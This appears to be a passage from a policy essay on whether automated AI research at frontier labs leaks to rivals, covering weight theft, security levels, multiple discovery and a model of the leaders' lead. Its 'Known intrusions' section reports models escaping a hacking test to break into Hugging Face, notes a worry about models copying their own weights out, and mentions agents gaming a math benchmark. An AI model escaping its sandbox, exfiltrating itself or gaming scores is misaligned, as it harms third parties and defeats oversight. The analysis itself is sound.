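In 2026 labs held back some of their best models, though not for the reasons the interviewees gave most often. In June the US Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's most advanced models, Mythos and Fable, because it feared that China and other countries could use them against American interests. Kundu reports in *Anthropic accuses China's Alibaba of stealing Claude's AI capabilities* that Anthropic then disabled public access to both worldwide. That withdrawal was temporary and the government forced it, so it is weak evidence of whether a company would give up revenue by choice. In September OpenAI cancelled the launch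 of a new model over safety concerns. When METR assessed Anthropic's research in the autumn, Anthropic also had several fully trained models that it had not released.

All of these companies kept selling weaker models, as several interviewees had predicted. One interviewee expected labs to train a large model, keep it private partly because of the risk of distillation, and distil it themselves into cheaper models for customers. A lab that does this keeps its revenue and gives rivals only a weaker model to imitate.

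Some evidence suggests that this slows copying. Infobae reports that Zhipu, another of the accused Chinese labs, first tried to extract Fable's hacking abilities, but gave up when Fable's defences proved harder to get past and turned to the older Opus 4.6.

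## Theft of weights, code and research records

A lab that keeps its best model off the market still has to store the model's weights on its computers, along with its code and the notes its AI researchers write. Theft could therefore replace gossip and job moves as the main way discoveries get out. Thieves could also take more from an automated lab than from today's labs, because they could copy the AI researchers themselves.

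### A workforce in a file

A rival that steals an ordinary chatbot can sell its answers or write software with it, but the rival's own staff still have to build the next model. If the stolen model can do research, it can help them build it. In *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, a report for the American think tank Institute for Progress, Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) expect foreign adversaries to make the weights of such a model a priority, because they could use it to automate the training of their own models.

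The size of this staff depends on the thief's hardware. If the lab runs 50,000 copies of its research model, a thief with a tenth of the lab's hardware could run 5,000. That ratio is plausible, since Fist and colleagues estimate that the United States has about ten times as much computing power for AI as China. The copies would also need chips for their experiments, so the thief could not use all its hardware to run the copies themselves.

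A rival that hires one engineer away from the lab gains far less labor than it would by stealing the model's weights, but probably more of the lab's recent knowledge, for the reasons given in "Whether AI researchers keep secrets".

| | An engineer hired away | Stolen weights | Stolen research records |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the rival gets | Her memory and her future work | As many AI researchers as its hardware can run | Methods for building its own models |
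| What else it needs | A good offer | Chips, and engineers to set the model up | Chips, data and the skill to apply the methods |
| How the gain ages | She keeps learning | The copy falls behind the lab's next model | Each method is useful until a better one replaces it |
| Whether the lab notices | Yes, when she resigns | Perhaps not | Perhaps not |

The lab may not notice a theft, because the original files stay in place. SecurityWeek points out that a skilled intruder can copy the weights without altering them.

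Stolen weights are useful immediately, whereas a stolen insight is useful mainly to someone who can build models with it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add that a thief who can't build models could still sell the insight to someone who can, or use it to fix one particular weakness.

Automating research makes stealing weights more like stealing insights. A stolen model that does research can look for new insights, so the weights would also help the thief build later models. The model could supply some of the skill needed to apply a stolen insight, but the thief would still need the chips.

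A rival that could rent such a workforce might still steal it, because a lab can cut off a customer, watch what the customer does and keep its best model to itself. A thief with the weights avoids these limits and can also try to remove the model's safeguards. Saving money is not the main reason, judging by an Anthropic experiment described below, in which each AI researcher cost about $22 an hour to run.

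### Knowledge in logs and shared notes

Human researchers write up what worked, mention some failures to colleagues and forget the rest. AI agents have to write down more, because another agent can build only on work it can read about.

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes how such records arose in an Anthropic experiment. Nine copies of Claude worked on the open problem of how to train a strong model when the only supervisor is a weaker one. Each agent had its own isolated workspace, but all nine posted their findings to a shared forum and uploaded snapshots of their code to shared storage. The team kept the important logs outside the workspaces so that no agent could delete them by accident.

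In five days and 800 hours of combined work, the agents' best method closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor and a strong model trained on correct answers. Two of the human researchers had spent seven days tuning earlier methods and closed 23%.

Automation can make a single theft more complete, at least if the lab lets its agents read each other's work. Someone who copied the forum and storage used by Wen and colleagues' nine agents would have had all their findings and code, while bribing one member of a nine-person team would have revealed only what that person knew. (Nobody needs to steal these particular methods, because the code is public.)

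It is less clear that a thief could use what they took. Some of the high scores in such records are misleading. On a set of mathematics problems, the agents noticed that the most common answer was often the right one, which let them score well without solving the research problem. Good methods may also fail in a new setting. When Wen and colleagues tried two of the agents' methods on new kinds of data, both worked on mathematics, but only one worked on computer code.

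Wen and colleagues then tried one of the best ideas on a commercial model, Claude Sonnet 4, with Anthropic's own training systems. The gain was half a point, too little to distinguish from chance. They suspect they applied the idea badly. If people with the agents' notes and the right equipment could not get it to work, a thief with different hardware and models would probably have trouble too.

A thief could use a model to sort through the records, which makes their volume less of an obstacle. Wen and colleagues had Claude sort the agents' ideas into eleven families and score how complicated the code was. They also summarise each of five methods in less than a page of pseudocode. Records of failures are useful too, because a rival that knows what doesn't work can skip those experiments. A thief who also took the weights would have the model that wrote the notes, so stealing both would be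 more useful than stealing either alone.

Records are also much easier to steal than model weights because the files are smaller. If a lab let no more than 5 gigabytes a day leave its research network, a thief would need 200 days to copy out a model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, but only a few minutes to copy out tens of thousands of lines of training code. A cap like this protects large models fairly well and smaller ones less well, but it hardly protects insights.

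### RAND's five levels

RAND introduced its five security levels in a 2024 report on protecting weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended the levels to insights. The people and budgets in the table are RAND's rough measure of the strongest attack each level should stop.

| Level | Attacker | People, time and budget | Examples of what the lab adds to protect insights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 | Intrusion detection |
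| 2 | Professional opportunists | One expert, several weeks, $10,000 | Sharing sensitive research only with the teams that need it |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten experts, several months, $1 million | Formal compartments, monitoring of staff behaviour |
| 4 | Leading state groups, standard operations | 100 experts, a year, $10 million | Networks cut off from the internet, two-person access |
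| 5 | The most capable states, top priorities | 1,000 experts, several years, $1 billion | Fully isolated sites, vetted staff, separate suppliers for each compartment |

A lab can aim for a higher security level for its weights than for its insights, and weights are easier to protect. From the second level up, RAND recommends keeping weights only on servers, not laptops. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think it may be impossible to isolate insights completely, because they are in people's heads, documents and conversations. But if AI systems do the research on the lab's servers and few people need to see it, the lab could keep most of its insights where it keeps its weights. The records would then be more valuable to a thief, but the lab would have fewer places to guard.

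Using AIs as researchers would spare a lab many of the burdens that the top two levels place on staff, such as travel limits and on-site housing. Level 4 also requires compulsory holidays, partly so that irregularities can surface while staff are away, and level 5 bans remote work on insights. The people directing the research would still have to accept these burdens, but a lab could house 20 people on site much more easily than 500.

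However, most of the measures protect machines and buildings. Of the 49 measures that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add for insights at levels 4 and 5, they class only 11 as personnel security. A few of the others, such as soundproof rooms and privacy screens, would also matter less with fewer people to overhear. The specialists from traditional cybersecurity questioned whether some of these physical measures were worth the money, while most of those from intelligence work considered them essential against states.

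The remaining security measures are expensive and slow to put in place. They include disconnected networks, shielding against stray radio signals, frequent replacement of hardware and independent checks on where the hardware came from. Fist and colleagues cite a RAND estimate of $277 million to $345 million for a large secure data centre that runs finished models. The higher figure is only about 2% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. But a lab that automates research also has to protect the computers it uses to train models and run experiments, and protecting those would cost far more.

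Time may be the bigger problem, since Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that level 5 sites can take years to build and may need the government's help. Fist and colleagues say that no commercial AI data centre is close to that level, and that AI companies cannot currently stop a capable state from stealing their weights. Labs do not publish their levels, but the speaker in *Security*, an undated talk on protecting data centres and weights, guessed that most leading labs were finishing level 2 and moving towards level 3, with a few perhaps starting on level 4. If the guess is roughly right, a lab could automate its research well before it could protect the results from a determined state.

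### Known intrusions

No theft of a leading developer's unreleased weights appears to have been publicly confirmed in 2025 or 2026. This is weak evidence that none happened, since a lab might not notice a theft or might keep quiet about it. Weights have leaked in other ways. In early 2023 Meta shared the weights of its first LLaMA model with approved researchers, and about a week later someone posted them online.

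Outsiders have reached AI companies' internal records. The New York Times reported in 2024 that a hacker had got into an OpenAI staff forum the year before and taken details of how the company designed its technology, but had not reached the systems where it builds its models. In January 2025 the security company Wiz found a DeepSeek database open to the internet, with more than a million lines of logs that included users' chats and secret keys, though apparently no training methods. The OpenAI case is more like the risk an automated lab would face, because the lab's agents would also discuss their work on a forum, and in much more detail.

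In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack when they got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Claims Its AI Models Went Rogue and Hacked Another Company* reports that the models exploited weaknesses in OpenAI's research environment and Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face said the intrusion exposed a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials.

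The models were looking for answers to the test, not for weights or training methods, and Hugging Face is not a frontier developer. But OpenAI is a frontier developer, and its own models had entered parts of its research systems where it did not want them. An AI researcher would not have to break into a lab as an outside thief would, because it already works there. Fist and colleagues worry that a model might soon be able to copy its own weights out of a lab and run on rented servers.

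According to Conger in *Autonomous Threat*, OpenAI responded with strict controls on its infrastructure and said they would slow its research. OpenAI did not say by how much.

### A warning from 2024 and a forecast for 2027

In his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner worried most that China would steal the weights of an automated AI researcher just before an intelligence explosion. China could then start its own explosion, even if it had been far behind. He thought that China would gain little from stealing GPT-4, OpenAI's best-known model at the time, and that labs therefore had a few years to learn to protect weights.

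He considered insights more urgent. He predicted that without better security, American labs would leak key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months. That period ended in mid-2026, and nobody has publicly confirmed such a leak, though one may have happened without outsiders being able to tell. He had also expected American labs to be years ahead if they kept their secrets, but Fist and colleagues put the actual lead at about eight months. A leak could explain the difference, but so could distillation, published research and Chinese labs' own discoveries.

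Aschenbrenner accepted that security would slow research, but argued that the United States would still do better to make discoveries at 90% of full speed and keep them than to work at full speed and lose them all. His argument depends on security preventing most leaks, because a lab that slows down and loses its discoveries anyway is worse off than before.

*AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, presents a forecast as a story. In February 2027, China steals the weights of Agent-2, a research model that OpenBrain, a fictional American company, has kept to itself. An AI system monitoring the company's network notices the transfer too late to stop it. China steals no other models in the story. After the theft it is only a few months behind, so a second one would gain it less, and OpenBrain has better security by then.

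*Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025) explains the security reasoning behind the story. Dean rated the protection of weights and of algorithmic secrets separately, more than a year before RAND published its own levels for insights.

The forecast assumes that a lab will have a model good enough at research to be worth a major operation to steal, and that the lab will be unable to stop a state from stealing it. Fist and colleagues' assessment supports the second assumption, and labs are getting closer to building such a model. The month and the details are guesses. Kokotajlo's forecasting record is mixed, according to the scenario itself. In 2021 he foresaw export controls on AI chips and $100 million training runs, but he got many other things wrong.

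### Attackers and defenders with the same tools

The attack on Hugging Face suggests that AI makes such thefts easier. Business Standard's *OpenAI models carry out hack in hours that may usually take weeks* reports that the models took hours, and cites people familiar with the matter who said a talented hacker would typically need a couple of weeks. Barry (2026), in *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face*, writes that Epoch AI had expected frontier models to be capable of this, based on expert assessments and tests of hacking ability. Fist and colleagues report that AI's hacking ability doubles about every five months.

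However, the company with the best model can use it for defence before anyone else has one as good. Fist and colleagues think this might let defenders stay ahead of attackers, because they can find and repair flaws first. Anthropic and OpenAI have given new hacking models to a small group of organisations for this purpose before any wider release. If Chinese models are eight months behind and ability doubles every five months, the leader's model would be about three times as capable by that measure. An automated lab could also use thousands of copies to check its own code, which no human security team could match.

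This advantage depends on attackers using weaker models. If they steal the leader's model or rent it under false names, they have the same one. Defenders also have to fix the flaws the model finds, and repairing and testing a large system takes longer than finding a flaw in it. AI does much less to stop somebody from bribing a technician or tampering with hardware before delivery.

Safeguards can also hinder defenders. The models that attacked Hugging Face were running without their usual safeguards. When the company investigated the break-in, the safeguards on commercial models blocked its requests, so it used a Chinese model instead. A leading lab wouldn't have this problem with its own models, but its smaller suppliers might, and an attacker can reach a lab through its suppliers.

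In the long run, AI seems somewhat more likely to help those defending a leading lab's own software than those attacking it, as long as the lab keeps its model to itself and fixes the flaws it finds. The next few years look riskier, because attackers can already use AI while labs are still far from the highest security levels. Nobody seems to have measured AI's net effect on theft from AI labs.

By the formula in "The case that AI researchers would keep discoveries inside", total leakage returns to its old level when g = hc/(1 − h), where h is the share of leaks that people carry, c is the share of those that automation stops, and g is the growth in all other leaks. If people carry 80% of leaks and automation stops 90% of those, other leaks would have to rise to 4.6 times their present level to cancel the benefit. If people carry only half, other leaks would have to rise to 1.9 times their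 present level. Theft is too irregular for these averages to describe well. A lab might lose very little to theft in most years, so the fourth premise would seem to hold, and then a thief might copy several years of research records in one operation.

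## Rivals that automate at the same time

A lab that stopped all theft and gossip could still lose its lead, because a rival can make the same discovery itself. The argument's fifth premise is that rivals will not do this soon.

An invented example shows how much this premise matters. Suppose a leading lab has 100 secret insights, and 40 of them leak to a rival within a year. Through its own research, the rival would find half of those 40 and half of the other 60 in the same year. With the leaks, it ends the year with 70 insights, the 40 that leaked and 30 of the others. If the leader stopped every leak, the rival would still find 50. Perfect secrecy would therefore deprive the rival of only 20 insights, although it would get some of the other 50 later than it would with leaks.

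Now suppose the rival automates too, and its research goes twice as fast. It finds half of the 100 insights in the first six months and half of the rest in the next six, for a total of 75. That is more than it knew when 40 leaked, even though none leak now. The leader would also discover more in that time, and "How fewer leaks would change the lead" covers the resulting gap. The fifth premise depends on whether rivals are automating as well and whether their AI researchers would find the same things.

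### How far each lab has automated

Companies choose their own measures of automation and calculate the results themselves.

| Company | Claim | What the company counts |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude leads 26% of AI research and development (August 2026), up from under 1% in February | Work rated at level 4 on Epoch AI's scale, where a person still supervises |
| OpenAI | It has an automated "research intern" (September 2026) | Well-defined research tasks that the system can do under human direction |
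| Google | AI generates 50% of new code (early 2026) | New code at the company, whether or not it is for AI research |

Mint reports that Anthropic based its figure on internal work records, including Slack messages. Anthropic also found that AI at least collaborates on more than 90% of the work. OpenAI used the same Epoch AI list of research tasks, but only to sort its agents' output by type of work, so its results are not comparable with Anthropic's. OpenAI also reported that by mid-August its median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at customer prices, and one in ten was using more than $7,000 worth.

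The Google figure, which Chan and colleagues take from its parent company Alphabet, reveals the least about research. Writing code is only part of the work, and speeding it up exposes the next slowest part. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that people's review of the code has become the bottleneck at Anthropic. The company called this an example of Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If a task takes up a share p of the total time and becomes s times as fast, the whole process becomes

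1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times as fast. Suppose coding takes 40% of the time and AI makes it ten times as fast. Research then speeds up by a factor of about 1.6, and even instant coding would only raise that to 1.7.

Figures for Meta, xAI and the Chinese labs are scarcer. In April 2025 Mark Zuckerberg predicted that AI would do perhaps half of Meta's software development within a year. Toner and colleagues found that evidence on automation depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release. Outsiders therefore cannot rank the labs by how much they have automated, because a lab that publishes nothing may have automated as much as one that publishes a lot.

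A rival may not need a leading model of its own to automate its research. If Anthropic's accusation against Alibaba is true, Alibaba was already using Claude to work on training methods.

### How much faster Anthropic's research has become

Automation makes rediscovery more likely only if it speeds up research. The best evidence on whether it does comes from Anthropic, whose own estimates of the speedup rose during the autumn of 2026.

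In August, Anthropic published a report that put the speedup from AI at less than a factor of two. A private version was less certain, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). Its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a factor above two plausible. In September, the documentation for its model Opus 5.5 put the speedup at 1.5 or more, according to thezvi, and the later documentation for Haiku 5.5 put it at about 1.7. METR's November assessment put it at 1.9. METR's figure was higher than the one for Haiku because it included new models that Anthropic had not released, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

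METR's figure is the rate at which Anthropic's benchmark scores have risen since October 2025, divided by the earlier rate. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, which would mean that AI alone raised the pace by roughly 70%. Benchmarks over-represent tasks whose results are easy to check, so they may exaggerate the improvement.

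No outsider has published a similar assessment of OpenAI, Google or a Chinese lab. When METR included models from all developers, its estimate fell to 1.4. METR says this could be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than others do, so the drop doesn't necessarily show that rivals are speeding up less.

OpenAI reports that its researchers ran more experiments per person in August 2026 than in any other month since it began counting in January 2025. It adds that its computing power had also grown, so AI was not the only possible cause. Still, at least two leading labs have evidence that they are working faster, and the premise requires the leader's rivals to make little or no progress.

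### Discoveries made more than once

Independent discovery was common long before AI. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently. For example, Newton and Leibniz independently invented calculus, and Darwin and Wallace independently arrived at natural selection. Ogburn and Thomas argued that an invention requires able people and earlier knowledge to build on. Once both exist, somebody will probably make the invention, and often several people will.

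Another sociologist, Robert Merton, went further in *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961), arguing that multiple discovery is the normal case and that many discoveries seem to have only one author because other researchers working toward them stopped when they saw the result in print. He and Elinor Barber had studied 264 multiple discoveries, of which 179 had two independent discoverers and 51 had three.

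If Merton was right that researchers stop looking for a discovery when they hear someone else has made it, then keeping the leader's discovery secret gives rivals no reason to stop looking for it.

But multiple discoveries do not prove that any particular discovery was inevitable. In *Little Science, Big Science* (1963), the historian of science Derek de Solla Price imagined 1,000 blindfolded men each reaching for one apple on a tree that has 1,000. On average, 368 apples have no one reaching for them, 368 have one man, 184 have two and 61 have three. The last two numbers are close to Merton's 179 and 51, so chance alone could produce much the same pattern.

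Price's model is kinder to the fifth premise than Merton's theory. Of the apples that anybody reaches for, 58% have only one taker, so a lab could keep many of its discoveries to itself just because nobody else happened to look there. Automation weakens that protection by adding pickers. With an average of m pickers per apple, the share of picked apples that have only one taker is

m·e⁻ᵐ / (1 − e⁻ᵐ).

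Doubling the number of pickers raises m from 1 to 2 and lowers the share from 58% to 31%. In reality, each discovery makes others possible, so the tree also grows. Unlike the blindfolded pickers, researchers tend to look first where they expect the largest gains, so important insights are more likely than minor ones to have several discoverers.

Multiple discovery happens in AI too. Several researchers separately worked out backpropagation, the standard way of training neural networks, between 1970 and the mid-1980s. On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 and Moonshot presented its own, Kimi k1.5. Both companies had trained their models by reinforcement learning, without searching through a tree of steps or grading each step separately. They had probably not copied each other's papers, which came out on the same day. But both had seen OpenAI's o1 four months earlier,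 and engineers at the two companies may have talked.

Ogburn and Thomas's explanation also suggests that rediscovery might become rarer if all labs stop publishing. Today's labs build on the same published research, so the next step for one is often the next step for the others. If they build on their own secrets instead, their knowledge will overlap less each year, and a discovery that follows easily from one lab's earlier work may be hard for a rival to reach. Secrecy might therefore protect a lab poorly in the first year but better after several.

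### Whether AI researchers think alike

Automated researchers at different labs might have the same ideas more often than human researchers do. Several studies have found that language models are surprisingly repetitive, though most of these studies did not look at AI research.

The closest study is *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* by Si, Yang and Hashimoto, which appeared as a preprint in 2024 and at a conference in 2025. They had a model generate 4,000 ideas on each of several topics in language-model research, but only about 200 per topic remained after they removed near-duplicates. Human experts still rated the AI's ideas as more novel, on average, than ideas from human researchers, so a model can generate unusual ideas and still repeat them often.

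Those ideas all came from one model, but rival labs would use different ones. For *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang, Chai and colleagues asked 25 models to write a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Nearly all the answers compared time to a river or, less often, to a weaver. Different companies had built the models but trained them on much of the same text and tuned them in similar ways.

Models also make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them. If this also holds for research, rival labs' AI researchers might become more alike as they improve.

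In Price's terms, models that produce similar ideas all reach for the same part of the tree. If 1,000 pickers reach for only 500 of the apples, there are two pickers per apple, and the share of picked apples with only one taker falls to 31%, just as it did when the number of pickers doubled. But fewer apples get picked in total. Labs whose AI researchers produce similar ideas would leave more undiscovered, which gives each lab a reason to make its own researchers less predictable.

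This evidence doesn't settle what happens in a real laboratory, where a researcher's second idea depends on how the first one turned out. Writing a metaphor about time involves no such feedback. Two agents that start with the same idea can soon be working on different problems if their hardware or data differ. Agents that start with different ideas can also converge, because experiments rule out the ones that don't work. Labs can instruct their agents to avoid familiar methods, though that worked badly in Prime Intellect's experiment. Human researchers are not especially diverse either, since many attended the same universities and read the same papers.

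The studies are some evidence that rival AI researchers would try the same first ideas, but they give little information about discoveries that come only after months of work.

### Discoveries that a rival cannot use

The strongest support for the fifth premise comes from insights that would do a rival little good, such as improvements that work only with the systems the lab made them for. In *AlphaEvolve* (2025), Google DeepMind describes an AI agent that writes programs, tests them and improves the best ones. The agent found a better rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres, which recovered on average 0.7% of the company's computing power worldwide. It also sped up an important calculation in training Google's Gemini models by 23%, cutting the training time by 1%. A company with different machines and different jobs could not simply copy these results.

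A discovery specific to one company's data centres protects that company's lead only if rivals cannot find their own equivalents. If the leader made the discovery with an AI agent, a rival could use a similar agent to tune its own data centres. The two companies would then have different discoveries worth about the same amount, and the leader would gain no advantage from the rival being unable to use its discovery.

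AI-made insights might also be too hard for people to understand. Chan and colleagues suggest that AI research could rely on unfamiliar mathematics, and Toner and colleagues expect it to produce fewer results that people can understand. This would make leaks less useful, since an engineer who changes employers can't explain an insight she didn't understand. But a rival's AI systems could still find the same result, and they might not need it in readable form. For now, AI-made insights are often easy to read. AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule is a short piece of code, and Google DeepMind counted its readability as an advantage.

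How easily other labs can read and reuse later insights will depend on what kind of research AI systems do. If they work as people do, trying many small changes to data, training and code, their findings should transfer about as well as human ones. If they instead redesign themselves in ways unlike anything in today's research, one lab's findings could be useless at another. The evidence so far favours the first possibility, because AI systems write ordinary code with ordinary tools, and the PowerCool technique transferred easily from OpenAI's model to Anthropic's.

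Anthropic apparently thinks its own insights would work at other labs, judging by what it redacted from METR's assessment. A company would have little reason to hide methods that worked only on its own computers.

Computing power is probably a better defence than obscurity, because a lab needs chips to test ideas. OpenAI says computing power limits progress and may become a more important limit as other bottlenecks disappear. In August, new security rules restricted work on its Astra model, and the computing power OpenAI gave to this class of models fell by 59% in a week. Work on other models soon rose enough to offset about 85% of the decline, so OpenAI evidently had plenty of experiments it had lacked the chips to run.

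Suppose the leader has made a discovery and an equally large rival makes 1,000 random picks from Price's tree. The rival has a 63% chance of picking the same apple. A rival with a tenth of the chips might make only 100 picks, and its chance would be less than 10%. If the United States has about ten times China's computing power, as Fist and colleagues estimate, Chinese labs would be much less likely to repeat an American leader's discovery. The leader would have much less protection against another American company with data centres of similar size.

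The random picks exaggerate the advantage, because a rival with few chips will choose its experiments more carefully. It can also try a technique on a small model first, as the speedrun contestants did. The leader's extra computing power matters most for insights that appear only in very large training runs, where small experiments may mislead and each failure uses a lot of computing power.

### What the four-month lag can show

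In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that open models, whose weights anyone can download, trailed closed ones by about four months. The gap would probably be much larger if rivals could neither copy nor rediscover the leaders' insights.

Other comparisons also show a close race. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives scores from Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers without knowing which model wrote which. In March 2026 Anthropic led with 1,503 points, followed by xAI with 1,495, Google with 1,494 and OpenAI with 1,481. On the Elo scale, borrowed from chess, a lead of d points means that the leader should win a comparison with probability

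1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

Anthropic's 22-point lead over OpenAI means voters should prefer its answers about 53% of the time. Against DeepSeek, which had 1,424 points, the figure is about 61%. The best closed model led the best open one by 3.3%, up from 0.5% in August 2024.

The leader also changes often. In late October 2026 Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests. On 9 November Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and regained first place, with 65 points to Google's 60, according to *Anthropic представила Claude Fable 5.2 и Mythos 5.2* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had 57.

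All these comparisons cover released models. Toner and colleagues note that labs often use new models for their own research before releasing them, so a lab can be further ahead than its products suggest. thezvi points out that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could argue that its progress had not accelerated, apart from one jump with the first Mythos model. That argument is weaker once the unreleased models are included. The lag between labs could therefore be growing even if the lag between their products stays at four months.

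Even a perfect measurement of the lag would not reveal its cause. A rival could be four months behind because it learns every insight through leaks and takes four months to apply each one, because it makes every discovery independently four months later, or because it distills the leader's models without finding out how they work. Real rivals probably combine all three. They also read published papers, and developers of open models publish especially many.

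If the leader stopped all leaks, the first rival would fall further and further behind, while the second would be unaffected. The four-month lag alone therefore doesn't prove that discoveries are leaking or that secrecy is pointless, because either conclusion assumes which kind of rival the leader has.

Better evidence would have to come from individual discoveries. A rival's dated records can show that it was working on a method before it could have heard of the leader's version, as DeepSeek's earlier paper on its reinforcement learning algorithm does in part. Automated labs will have far more such records, because their agents log failed experiments as well as successful ones. A lab accused of stealing a technique could use those logs in its defence, since American trade secret law allows independent discovery, but it would have little reason to share them outside court.

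## How fewer leaks would change the lead

A lab that keeps more of its discoveries secret should pull further ahead of its rivals. How much further depends on whether one measures the lead in ideas or in time. Kokotajlo confused the two in a 2019 post, where he argued that a leading project could survive without sales for a few years, and his later correction explains the difference well.

### Hoarded ideas

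The post assumed a "soft takeoff", in which progress is fast but gradual, as described in "What released products reveal", and is spread across many projects. Kokotajlo took this picture from the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. Many people inferred that no single project could then get far ahead, because none could innovate faster than all the others combined.

Kokotajlo answered with a simple model in which several projects discover innovations and decide whether to publish or hoard each one. A project can use its own hoard and everything that is public, so the project with the largest hoard has access to more innovations than any other, even if the rest of the world discovers far more in total. If having more innovations also helps a project find new ones, the leader's advantage grows. The leader keeps this advantage only if its hoard doesn't leak.

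He thought it could. He claimed that leaks and successful spying would become only a bit more common as research sped up, because people, companies, governments and the internet would still be much the same. He wasn't particularly confident of this and wanted someone to study it in depth. He pointed out that the Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project but still took four more years to build a bomb. England failed to keep its early industrial technology at home because spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out blueprints and expertise, but he thought whole economies were much leakier than AI projects.

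Kokotajlo thought there was at least a 30% chance that a soft takeoff would give one project a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning the ability to take over the world if it chose to. He argued that a 30-year technological lead had been enough at several points in the past 300 years. For example, Germany in 1939 could have beaten the whole world of 1910. If progress were 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should be enough.

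In his scenario, the leader starts a year ahead, but leaks, spying and sales cut the lead to six months. He compared those six months to a lead of 15 to 150 years in the industrial era, but multiplying six months by 10 to 100 gives only 5 to 50 years. At the low end, the lead would be well short of the 30 years he had said his project needed.

### Two cars on a ramp

Kokotajlo found a more serious mistake himself. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, posted around January 2021, he wrote that he had confused a lead in ideas (how much the leader knows that a rival doesn't) with a lead in time (how long the rival will take to reach the leader's current position).

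He compared the projects to two identical cars that enter a highway ramp three seconds apart. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows, but the second car still passes every point three seconds after the first. Similarly, if all projects hoard all their ideas, the leader's lead in ideas grows while its lead in time stays the same.

Real projects also use public discoveries. Kokotajlo supposed that the leader finds 10% of its new ideas itself and gets the other 90% from public research, which helps the second project equally. The leader gets slightly further ahead, but both projects soon advance so fast that the second needs much less time to reach the leader's current position than it did at the start.

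Suppose the leader has 300 ideas that its rival lacks, and both gain 100 ideas a year. The rival is three years behind. If public research speeds up until both gain 1,000 ideas a year, the same 300 ideas are a lead of less than four months.

Kokotajlo concluded that keeping a three-year lead throughout a soft takeoff would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year one during the twentieth century. He told a commenter that his core argument now led to nearly the opposite conclusion. He still thought one company could probably gain a decisive advantage if it did 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years.

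The correction is weaker for labs that automate in secret, because it depends on public research. If AI systems inside a few companies do most of the research and those companies stop publishing, each company's progress will depend mostly on its own work and on what leaks.

### An equation for the gap

A small model can separate the effect of leaks from the effect of a rival's own research. The numbers are invented for illustration. Let G be the leader's lead in ideas, measured in years of the leader's progress before automation. The leader makes progress at pace a and the rival at pace b, and leaks close a share λ of the gap per year:

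dG/dt = a − b − λG.

Public research adds the same amount to a and b, so it does not affect G.

Suppose that before automation a = 1, b = 0.7 and λ = 1. The gap then settles at (a − b)/λ = 0.3, where leaks shrink it as fast as the leader widens it. That is a lead of 3.6 months, close to Epoch AI's finding that open models trailed closed ones by four months. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and colleagues imagined the leader's American rivals 3 to 9 months behind. At a leak rate of 1, about 63% of today's secrets would leak within a year and the rest later, because leaks act continuously on whatever is still secret.

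Now suppose automation makes research five times as fast. This is far above METR's estimate of 1.9 for Anthropic, but not extreme among forecasts of an intelligence explosion. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, from the research organisation Forethought, gives about a 60% chance that such an explosion would compress at least three years of progress into one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress at least ten.

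Starting from G = 0.3, the gap after t years is

G(t) = (a − b)/λ + [0.3 − (a − b)/λ]e^(−λt),

or 0.3 + (a − b)t if nothing leaks. If both labs speed up, a = 5 and b = 3.5. If only the leader does, b stays at 0.7.

| Who speeds up | Leak rate λ | Lead in ideas after half a year | Lead in ideas after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both labs | 1 | 0.77 | 1.34 |
| Both labs | 0.5 | 0.90 | 2.01 |
| Both labs | 0 | 1.05 | 3.30 |
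| Only the leader | 1 | 1.87 | 3.76 |
| Only the leader | 0.5 | 2.14 | 5.55 |
| Only the leader | 0 | 2.45 | 8.90 |

The rows with λ = 0.5 are close to the earlier example in which 55% of leakage remains after automation.

Over six months, the lead depends much more on whether the rival automates than on whether leaks stop. If both labs automate, stopping every leak raises the lead from 0.77 to 1.05. If the rival fails to automate, the lead rises to 1.87 even though leaks continue. The rival's own research narrows the gap from the first day, while most of the leader's new discoveries do not have time to leak in six months.

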